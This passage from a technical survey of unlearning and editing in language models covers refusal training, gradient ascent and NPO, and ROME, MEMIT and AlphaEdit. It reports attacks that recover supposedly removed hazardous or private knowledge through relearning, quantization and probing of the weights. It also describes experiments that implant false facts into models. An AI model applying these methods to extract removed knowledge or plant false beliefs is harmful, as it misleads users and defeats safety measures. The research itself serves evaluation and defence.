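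They also tried adding refusals to a model that had already lost most of its knowledge of the subject. They first applied RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states on hazardous text, and then applied either IDK+AP (the combination is called RMU+IDK) or their own method, ReVa. BLUR in the table is a variant of RMU.

| Model | Refuses at first | Refuses in both rounds | Share of refusals that last |
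|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | .19% | 14% |
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 76% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

With RMU alone, the model almost never said it did not know. When asked about the withdrawn painkiller Vioxx, it made up a description. With RMU+IDK, the model refused nearly two thirds of the questions but maintained fewer than half of those refusals.

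The test can't show whether the fall from 63.41% to 26.17% reflects recovered knowledge. The follow-up asks only whether the model is sure, so a model that can't answer the original question can still fail by changing its position. The test also suits only refusals that claim ignorance. If a model refuses because of a policy but can answer, "no" is the truthful reply to "are you sure you don't know?", yet the test counts it as inconsistent. The two-round rate measures how stable a stated position is, and multiple-choice accuracy is better evidence about knowledge.

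### How ReVa works

ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment, trains on a model's internal activations (the numbers each layer computes while processing text) rather than on written refusals. Gu and colleagues first wrote 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a made-up man has in his brain, and instructed the RMU-treated model to admit when it didn't know. For each question, they recorded the activations at the last position before the reply began. They averaged these over the 20 questions to get a refusal vector r for each layer, which roughly represents the model's state when it is about to admit ignorance.

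They then trained the model on text about hazardous biology, using the loss

L = average over tokens of ‖M(t) − c·r‖²

where M(t) is the activation for token t at one chosen layer and c is a constant. The loss falls as the model's state on such text approaches the state recorded before an admission of ignorance. A second, heavily weighted term keeps its activity on ordinary Wikipedia text as it was. Layer 18 of 32 worked best. The training took about 6 minutes, against 211 for IDK+AP.

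After RMU and ReVa, the model answered 30.56% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With about 1,200 questions, that is more than four standard errors above guessing, so the model kept some ability to pick the right option, using either remaining knowledge or clues in the wording. Over five rounds of follow-up questions, its rejection rate fell steadily from 63.98% to 25.49%.

Gu and colleagues also applied ReVa without RMU. Accuracy stayed at 64.73%, and the model refused only 2.43% of the questions. They take this as a sign that refusal without prior forgetting is superficial, but the model refused too rarely to support that conclusion. ReVa's refusals do seem to depend on RMU's earlier disruption of the model, which a memorized phrase would not. The refusals don't prove that the model detects a gap in its own knowledge, since the training itself put the model into the state that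 precedes a refusal.

Gu and colleagues want a model to be honest after unlearning, which means it should consistently acknowledge what it has lost. Deletion doesn't require this. If a retrained reference model makes up an answer, as the one for the invented authors did, correct deletion would reproduce that behaviour, and Gu and colleagues would count it as dishonest. For most users, admitting ignorance is clearly better than making up an answer, but a developer who adds this behaviour has gone beyond deletion and should describe it as a separate step.

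### Separating the refusal from the forgetting

In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) built that separation into the training of models that handle both images and text. They used invented people with portraits and biographies as data. One part of the loss lowers the probability of the words that carry the answer, such as a person's name. Another teaches the model to say in its own words that it does not know, and a third preserves its answers about people it is not meant to forget. They then removed one part of the loss at a time. In the table, "forced choice" means multiple choice with refusal disallowed, where guessing scores 25%. A language model graded the refusals out of 5.

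| Training | Correct in forced choice | Quality of refusals | Refuses questions about other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts | 15.83% | 4.42 | 1.16% |
| Without suppressing the answer | 50.00% | 4.10 | .53% |
| Without teaching refusal | 58.33% | 1.09 | 0% |
| Without preserving other answers | 8.33% | 5.00 | 100% |

The second row is the clearest case of a refusal hiding knowledge. The refusals are nearly as good as those of the full method, but the model still picks the right answer half the time when it has to choose. The model in the last row has the best refusals and the lowest accuracy, but it refuses every question about any person, so over-refusal needs to be measured separately.

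Chen and colleagues conclude that the parts do separate jobs, but the third row doesn't quite fit that conclusion. Suppressing the answer without teaching refusal left forced-choice accuracy at 58.33%, higher than teaching refusal without suppression did. Only the combination lowered accuracy. The full method's 15.83% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which could reveal the answer if the model systematically ranked it last. However, they found the correct answer spread over all four ranks. Always picking the option at one fixed rank would have succeeded at most 30% of the time, which is within the range expected by chance.

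Other researchers have found that refusal depends on an identifiable part of a model's internal activity, so a model can stop refusing and still keep the knowledge its refusals had hidden.

### "No idea" as a training target

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also train a model towards a refusal, and report that the forgetting is hard to reverse. Their method, JensUn, repeats the words "No idea" to the length of the original answer and trains the model to produce that. The difference from ordinary refusal training lies in the loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

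JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Unlike KL divergence, it has an upper limit and stays the same if the two distributions are swapped. For a fixed target text, training with KL divergence is equivalent to training with the supervised refusal loss above.

JSD's practical advantage comes at the start of training. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next target word, the total push on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) with KL divergence and q(1 − q)·log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. At q = .01, these are 1.98 and about .05. KL divergence therefore starts with a push about forty times larger, when the term protecting other knowledge exerts none because the model hasn't changed yet. Singh and colleagues found that this large early push damages the model in ways that later training doesn't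 repair. With JSD's smaller initial push, the two terms stay in balance.

Researchers tested JensUn on 100 questions about five little-known historical subjects, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They asked each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after other questions with their answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every reply was wrong. The original model, Llama-3.2-3B, gave at least one correct reply for 76% of the facts. After JensUn, this fell to 0%, while accuracy on related questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. Only 4.2% of replies to related questions were refusals or garbled fragments of refusals, though the rate reached 9% for questions close to the Cod Wars.

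Ordinary refusal training did far worse on questions about famous people. By the same strict measure, the original model answered 78.6% of the questions, and after refusal training it still answered 74.8%. JensUn reduced the share to 6.1% when removing 10 people at once and to 16.9% when removing 20.

The recovery test gives more information about the weights. Singh and colleagues trained the finished models further, on either unrelated facts or the related questions, and then asked about the forgotten facts again. This training was not supposed to contain the forgotten answers, so correct replies mostly had to come from knowledge the models still held.

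| Method and length of training | Known before | After unrelated facts | After related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, 200 steps | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| KL divergence, 400 steps | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

All four models look the same in the first column. Someone who only asked them questions would conclude that all four had lost the facts, which would be badly wrong for the two trained with KL divergence. The two JensUn models differ only in length of training, yet they are 20 points apart in the last column. A model's refusal to answer a question therefore doesn't establish whether the answer is still in its weights.

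JensUn's results are good evidence that training towards a refusal can do more than hide an answer. When Singh and colleagues trained a JensUn model on two of the five forgotten subjects, it recovered at most 9 of 60 facts about the other three. However, the questions were open-ended, so the model could always answer "No idea". The forced-choice questions that exposed IDK+AP would be a harder test. The results also cannot establish deletion, because the facts came from the model's original training and there is no model retrained without them for comparison.

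## Lowering the probability of an answer: gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Unlike refusal training, likelihood suppression gives the model no replacement answer. The two standard methods are gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). Much of the evidence that supposedly forgotten knowledge can come back concerns these and closely related methods.

### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

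Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set. The developer minimizes

L_GA = log p

averaged over the examples to forget. The hope is that reversed training roughly undoes the original training.

Suppose the answer is a single token. The model computes a score z_v for every possible token v and converts the scores into probabilities, p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ_u e^(z_u). If p is the probability of the correct token, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's score is 1 − p, so each step of gradient ascent lowers the score in proportion to 1 − p. Ordinary training raises the score by the same rule, so its updates shrink as p approaches 1. Under gradient ascent p approaches 0, so the updates grow toward their maximum size and stay near it. The loss being minimized, log p, also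 has no lowest value, and reducing p from .001 to .0001 lowers it by exactly as much as reducing p from .1 to .01.

A real model computes all its scores from shared weights, so lowering an answer's score without limit also damages the model's grammar and its knowledge of unrelated facts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. On the smallest forget set of TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop. A common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set, which limits the damage but leaves the unbounded term in the loss.

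The objective has another fault that slower training wouldn't fix. Gradient ascent pushes the probability of every answer in the forget set towards zero, but Lu and colleagues found that a retrained model gives these answers widely varying probabilities, because the remaining data makes some easier to guess than others.

### How NPO damps the update

Zhang, Lin and colleagues started from the preference loss used in refusal training and dropped the preferred answer, keeping only the rejected one. The loss for one example is

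L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model and β is a positive constant. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA multiplied by

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

W is 1 at the start, when p = p₀, and shrinks as p falls. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

The table applies both methods to the invented example of Wattenbach's birthplace, where the original model gives "Rantzau" a probability of .90. It uses β = 1. "Push" is the size of the derivative with respect to Rantzau's score.

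| Probability of "Rantzau" | Gradient ascent: loss | Gradient ascent: push | NPO: loss | NPO: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | −.11 | .10 | 1.39 | .10 |
| .50 | −.69 | .50 | .88 | .36 |
| .09 | −2.41 | .91 | .19 | .17 |
| .009 | −4.71 | .99 | .020 | .020 |
| .0009 | −7.01 | 1.00 | .002 | .002 |

At a probability of .50, W is 2 × .50/(.50 + .90) = .71, so the push is .71 × .50 = .36. In the last row, the answer's probability is almost zero, but gradient ascent still pushes about 500 times as hard as NPO.

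Smaller values of β weaken this effect. With β = .1, W would still be .67 in the last row. But p is the probability of the whole answer. If each token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less probable, W falls to about .02 even with β = .1, so the damping is much stronger for sentences than for single words.

NPO slows the model's drift from its original weights but does not stop it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier whose forget examples barely overlap, the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues object that NPO's gradient never reaches zero, whereas their own loss stops at a threshold. Weighted gradient ascent, another variant, multiplies each token's gradient by a power of that token's current probability.

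In a 2024 comparison by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, only NPO combined with training on the retain set came close to the retrained reference on TOFU's largest standard forget set while keeping the model useful. Their plot shows each method at its best epoch, which a developer without a retrained model couldn't identify. They also found that a moderate amount of training on the retain set improved forgetting. They suspect that this training preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model behaves like a retrained one, which writes fluent sentences with wrong details.

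### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to one, so any probability that "Rantzau" loses goes to other tokens. The derivative of log p with respect to any other token's score is −p_v, so gradient ascent raises each alternative's score in proportion to its current probability. The score for Berlin, at .04, rises more than the score for Geneva, at .03, so Berlin's lead grows. For answers of a sentence or more, the most probable alternatives are often paraphrases of the answer that the developer wants to remove.

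Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the squeezing effect in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*. In one of their TOFU examples, the original model answered that Hsiao Yun-Hwa "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the probability of that sentence had fallen from .98 to .06, and the model instead answered "She mainly writes in English", which had a word overlap of only .20 with the original sentence.

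To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the original answer. The most probable group was the closest. NPO's answers rated only slightly below that group and well above those of the retrained reference. Gradient ascent and NPO both initially made the probable alternatives even more probable. Gradient ascent later destroyed these alternatives along with the rest of the model, while NPO preserved them.

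*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar sequence for single tokens, in which suppression first promotes the second most likely token, which may be just as sensitive. Continued training then suppresses that token too and spreads the probability over random tokens. When the original model gives one token a very high probability, suppression moves the probability straight to random tokens.

Li and colleagues propose suppressing the model's own confident answers as well as the listed ones. On 10% of TOFU, with a one-billion-parameter model, this scored .59 on a combined measure of forgetting, against .58 for the retrained reference. Ordinary NPO also scored .58, so the measure detects paraphrased knowledge poorly. On 1% of TOFU, with an eight-billion-parameter model, the method scored only .37, against .53 for the reference.

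### Related text can bring the answers back

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to suppress a small model's knowledge of ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then trained the model on text that named one book by each author and asked it for the others. It recovered 20% to 40% of the missing titles, depending on how long the extra training lasted, though with only ten authors these percentages reflect only a few answers. A copy of the same model that had never seen TOFU recovered none after training on the same text, which shows that the text itself did not reveal the titles.

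They found the same pattern with hazardous knowledge that a model had learned in its original training. The original model's answers averaged 5.92 on a ten-point quality scale. NPO reduced this to 1, and then training on general background text, filtered to exclude the answers, raised it to 5.08.

An experiment with lists of first names suggests why. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", suppressed the lists, and then trained the model on text that stopped at "Anthony". The model produced the pair in every test after 17 steps when the pair had occurred seven times, but never when it had occurred once. Suppression had made both names improbable but left the association between them largely intact.

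Researchers still disagree about what kind of text revives an unlearned answer. In an earlier benchmark, text on the same subject worked best. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the benchmark used longer training on its larger datasets, which were also the more relevant ones. Most of the advantage vanished when every run had the same number of steps and was scored at its best point. In a test on Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler revived answers about as much as text about the characters did.

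They then tested the effects of a question's subject and form separately, using gradient ascent to suppress answers to TOFU questions that ask for authors' full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the same authors revived no names, but training on name questions about different authors revived them within a few steps. Gradient ascent had mostly suppressed the repeated phrase "The full name of the author is" and had suppressed the names much less, so the names returned once training restored the phrase. Rewording the questions in many ways before suppression prevented this recovery after 50 steps and did less damage to the model's other answers.

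In Hu and colleagues' experiment, lists of female names revived the pair in 20% of tests, and gibberish revived it in 9%. Lists of female names resemble the suppressed lists in both form and subject, so the results don't show which resemblance accounts for the difference.

### The control that a recovery test needs

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that some recovery tests add so much information that they re-teach the model and make unlearning look worse than it was. The remedy is again to give the same training to the retrained reference, or another model that never saw the forget set, and count only the difference between that model and the unlearned one.

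Suppose a suppressed model answers 60% of the questions after 50 training steps. If the reference reaches 55% after the same number of steps, nearly all of this is new learning. If the reference reaches only 10%, the obvious explanation for the other 50 points is knowledge that remained in the suppressed model. Both models must be trained on the same data and over the same range of learning rates. Since recovery can peak and then decline, a single measurement at the end may miss the peak.

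*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies this design to knowledge-graph embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent entities and the relations between them. The extra training includes none of the forgotten facts, and the score counts only recovery beyond what a retrained model shows after the same training.

Learning speed can also serve as the measure. *Lost but not erased* (2026) compares speech models that had lost their first language, German, with models that had never been trained on German. The second group provides a baseline, without which the number of training steps would show little about what the first group retained. The models that had lost German reached 70% accuracy in fewer steps. This gap was smallest when the researchers replaced the earliest layers, which suggests that traces of German remained there.

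A suppressed model may learn more slowly than the reference because the suppression method deliberately makes further training difficult, not because it removed more knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested one such method in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After trying many training settings, they reached the same accuracy as when they trained the original model.

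### Testing facts that the extra training cannot teach

When facts come from a large model's original training, there is rarely a model retrained without them to use as a reference. Deeb and Roger therefore choose facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated events. They suppress all the facts, train the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If the model answers those correctly, the knowledge must have still been in its weights after suppression.

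They count a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning would look the same had the fact been different, apart from the randomness of training. For example, the weights should look the same if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 rather than 1948. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I measures how much can be learned about one from the other. This is a stricter standard than deletion, since a model retrained without the deleted documents may still learn the year from other documents.

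Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU (which scrambles internal states) and training on random wrong answers. Their recovery rate is the treated model's accuracy after the extra training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For knowledge the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when the method had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%.

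The rate isn't corrected for guessing. A model that knows nothing would score about 25% on four-option questions, which is a rate of 31% if the original model scores 80%. With the same original model, a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which is still strong evidence of remaining knowledge.

This correction matters more for their other result. When they trained a model on invented birthdays and then suppressed that knowledge, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35%. A control model not trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same extra training. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what we would expect if none of the knowledge remained. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, so methods that succeed on TOFU may not work in the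 cases developers care about most.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was still in a model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers and suppressed them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and the extra training brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately in different places, and it doesn't suit skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

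### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model needs less memory. It gives the model no text from which to relearn the answers. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized models after suppression and found that much of the forgotten material returned. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels, the forget set, matched the original text. A score of 100 means a perfect match.

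| Model | Full precision | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0 | 17.9 |
| NPO with retain training | .4 | 66.0 |

At full precision, the NPO model scores far below the reference, which looks almost perfect if lower is always better, as is usually assumed. When rounded to 4 bits, the NPO model reproduces most of the text again. The reference barely changes, so rounding doesn't create this knowledge.

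Quantization to 4 bits can undo suppression because suppression changes the weights only slightly. With 4 bits, the distance between storable values is the largest weight divided by 8. If the largest weight is 200, the values are 25 apart, and everything between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If suppression moves a weight from 11 to 10, both values round to 0 and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the storable values are about 1.6 apart, so 11 and 10 round to different values, and quantization to 8 bits revived very little suppressed knowledge in the experiments.

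Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that methods which also protect the model's other abilities left 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% is relative to the original model at 4 bits, which recites less than it does at full precision. Averaging the recitation and question scores in their main results gives similar figures, 23% and 86%. The same calculation gives 38% and 50% for a reference model retrained without the forget set. The fair comparison for the 86% is therefore 50% rather than zero, so the effect is large but less dramatic than the headline figures suggest.

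The paper also tested larger weight changes, confined to the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. With gradient ascent, these changes kept recitation at zero even when the weights were quantized to 4 bits, but the model's score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to 0.

### When suppression is enough

A developer who promises only that a chatbot won't recite a protected novel doesn't have to remove the novel's influence. "She mainly writes in English" would satisfy that promise, since the original sentence is gone, but not a promise to remove private information about the author.

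To test the narrower promise, the developer should give the model many passages to continue and measure how much protected text it reproduces, word for word or nearly so. The test should be run on the model users will get, including any quantization, and the developer should also report how the suppression affected other answers. Comparison with a model retrained without the protected text isn't essential, but it helps show how much overlap to expect when a model hasn't trained on that text.

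A new suppression method should have to beat the original model, gradient difference, NPO with retain training, "I don't know" training, and a simple output filter that blocks long matches with the protected text. *K-Bench* (2026) describes methods that leave the weights unchanged as preserving general ability, so a suppression method that damages the model needs some advantage to justify the damage.

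Suppression may have an advantage over a filter because it stays in the weights when others download them, whereas anyone running the model can leave out a filter. But people who download a model can also quantize it or train it further, so any promise that covers them must also be backed by the recovery tests. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that refusal training gave way much more easily than suppression when they trained models on text of similar form, so suppression may be the better choice in that setting, even though it doesn't delete the knowledge.

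## Editing a fact: changing what the weights assert

In model editing, the developer chooses the new answer in advance, whereas likelihood suppression doesn't determine what the model says instead of the suppressed answer. Developers usually edit a model to correct a wrong or outdated fact, and people may have a legal right to have a model's false statements about them corrected. Researchers mostly test editing with false replacements, because a model is unlikely to give those answers already. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "radium" and says "krypton" after the edit.

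### Finding the layer

Later methods build on rank-one model editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it to test a theory about where models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They split a fact into a subject (Marie Curie), a relation (discovered) and an object (radium).

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer makes two additions to it. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds the output it computes from each token separately.

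To find out which contributions supply the fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which obscured the subject and made the right answer less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run. If the right answer became more probable again, the restored state mattered for recalling the fact.

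Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name ("Curie" in the example), recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention contribution. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

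According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME edits the same layer for every fact, chosen in advance from the averaged results of this search (layer 6 in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights).

### Writing the new value

An MLP contains two matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k, the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, v = Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that returns a value for each key. The edit needs a key that stands for Marie Curie and a value that leads the model to output "krypton".

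ROME computes the key, k\*, by running the model on "Marie Curie" preceded by various short random texts and averaging the keys at "Curie". It then searches for a value vector, v\*, that makes "krypton" probable after "Marie Curie discovered" when v\* replaces the MLP's output at "Curie". The search also penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "Marie Curie is a", to preserve the model's other information about her.

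Only then does ROME change the weights:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions keys usually take. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the edited layer returns exactly the new value for Marie Curie. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row.

The same formula shows what happens to other subjects. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

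(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Suppose keys had only two entries, C were the identity matrix and k\* were (2, 1). The denominator is then 5. For the key (1, −2), the numerator is 0, so its value doesn't change. For the key (1, 1), the numerator is 3, so its value receives 60% of the change meant for Marie Curie. Real keys have thousands of entries, which makes it easier to keep subjects separate, but an edit can still partly affect a subject with a similar key.

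### When an edit counts as successful

Editing has its own criteria, defined in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026). An edit has reliability if the model gives the new object when asked the edited question, generality if it also does so when the question is paraphrased, and locality if its answers to unrelated questions don't change.

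Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false replacements, to test all three. An edit passes if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. To test locality, they asked about similar subjects for which the old object is still correct. On GPT-2 XL, ROME passed on 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. The model still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of the similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also passed on 100% of the edited prompts, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

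An edit can meet these criteria without suppressing the old fact much. A model that gives "krypton" a probability of .5 and "radium" .4 passes, although "radium" is still its second most likely answer.

The natural reference for an edit is a model trained on the new fact, as if every relevant text had said that Marie Curie discovered krypton. The reference for deletion is a model retrained without texts that credit her with discovering either element. An edit can therefore match its own reference perfectly and still be a very poor deletion, as with the edit to Geneva in the invented example of Wattenbach's birthplace.

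### Thousands of edits: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and WISE

ROME changes one fact at a time, and the damage from repeated edits accumulates. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), changes many facts at once and spreads each change about evenly over several layers. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied edits one after another and found that models declined more gradually with MEMIT than with ROME, but MEMIT still steadily worsened their answers about unedited facts.

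AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent this by restricting the directions in which an edit may change the weights. The two methods add these matrices to W:

MEMIT: RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

AlphaEdit: RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, Kₚ holds those of earlier edits, and K₀ holds those of facts to preserve, estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. R is the difference between the new values and the ones W currently returns. MEMIT has to compromise between writing the new facts and preserving the old ones. AlphaEdit's matrix P removes from the weight change every direction that the preserved keys noticeably use, so the change barely affects the values W returns for K₀.

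After 2,000 edits to the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, AlphaEdit passed on 98.9% of the edited prompts and MEMIT on 65.7%. But even with AlphaEdit, accuracy on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. This drop is consistent with AlphaEdit's mathematics, which protects only the sampled keys in the edited layers, because the sample may not include facts about similar subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced these scores and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage didn't carry over evenly to newer model families. Large numbers of edits also damaged the models' general abilities and refusal behaviour, so a developer who edits thousands of facts should check that earlier refusal training still works.

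WISE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in a side memory. A routing step measures how strongly the side memory responds to each query. *WISE* (2024) reports that edited questions and their paraphrases go to the side memory, while almost all unrelated queries produce a weak response and stay with the main model. This is good for locality, but as a way to delete the old fact, WISE has the same weakness as an output filter, because "radium" is still in the main weights.

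### The facts that should have changed too

A model trained on texts saying that Marie Curie discovered krypton would presumably name krypton when asked what she discovered, and name her when asked who discovered krypton. A ROME edit changes the answer in only one direction. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

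Newer methods share the problem. Jung and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on a dataset about ripple effects, the consequences of an edit for related facts. It scored .98 on reliability but only .48 on generality and .29 on locality. Their own method, which leaves the weights unchanged and inserts relevant edited facts into the prompt, scored at least .96 on all three.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closest to a measured comparison with the natural reference. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-weight Llama model. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they edited one copy of the model with AlphaEdit and trained another on a mix of 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then set tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart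 oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

The trained models usually acted on the false fact in indirect tasks, and mostly continued to assert it when another model argued against it for several turns. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of the fact but not a coherent whole. Stating the false fact in the prompt instead worked well on the indirect tasks, but the models often abandoned the fact when challenged.

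The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. Slocum and colleagues described each fact in several paragraphs and had to break these into single-sentence edits, which isn't what the method was designed for. The trained model also only approximates the reference, since it had learned the true fact in its original training. Training worked less well for blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. In a smaller model, a classifier that read internal states could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though not the most plausible ones. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that a high score on the edited sentence and its paraphrases is weak evidence that a model has taken in the new fact.

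### Editing as a way to delete secrets

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Patil, Hase and Bansal proposed using model editing to delete private or dangerous facts. They considered unlearning a poor fit because it focuses on the influence of particular training examples, whereas the problem with a sensitive fact is that the model outputs it. They also wanted to protect these facts from people who can inspect the weights, which refusal training doesn't do.

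Their test counted a fact as exposed if it appeared among 20 candidate answers drawn from the edited model, because a home address isn't private if someone can narrow it down to 20 possibilities. Testers with access to the internals of an edited GPT-J recovered 38% of the "deleted" facts, and testers who could only send it text recovered 29%. An edit designed to resist the first kind of test lowered that recovery rate from 38% to 2.4%, but such defences did worse against tests they weren't designed for.

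The standard suits non-disclosure, which was their real concern. It doesn't measure deletion, because 20 guesses will sometimes include the answer even if the model never learned it. If the question asks for a European country, a model with no knowledge of the subject could easily list the right one. Running the same test on a model that had never seen the facts would show how much of the 38% came from guessing.

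### Overwritten or suppressed

ROME's formula edits a fact about Marie Curie by replacing the value that one layer returns for her. This would destroy the original fact if the model stored it only in that layer, but Holmov and colleagues argue that the fact survives elsewhere and that the edit only stops the model from retrieving it.

Their main evidence is a single mask that sets the weights at fixed positions in the edited matrix to zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others. A mask learned from some edits would undo others only if the edits depended on shared weights. On GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the edited layer's weights reversed 83% of the ROME edits in training and 82% of the unseen ones. An edit counted as reversed if the old object became more probable than the new one. For unseen MEMIT edits the figure was 74%, and on two newer models it ranged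 from 68% to 79% across the two methods.

Holmov and colleagues then compared what each part of the model contributes to the answer before and after an edit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added a signal about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers responded strongly to this signal, while the later MLPs behaved much as they had before. The mask removed the excess attention. On this reading, the later layers still process "radium", but a much stronger "krypton" signal overwhelms it.

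The edited model is also far too confident. The original GPT-2 XL gave the true object an average probability of .045, while the edited model gave the false one .87. A model trained on ordinary texts about krypton would probably have been about as unsure of krypton as the original was of radium. The edited model therefore differs from this natural reference even on the edited sentence, and a test of which object is more probable can't detect the difference.

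When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so ROME relies heavily on the weights under the mask. Holmov and colleagues conclude that successful edits require those weights, but "require" is too strong, since more than a third of the edits still worked.

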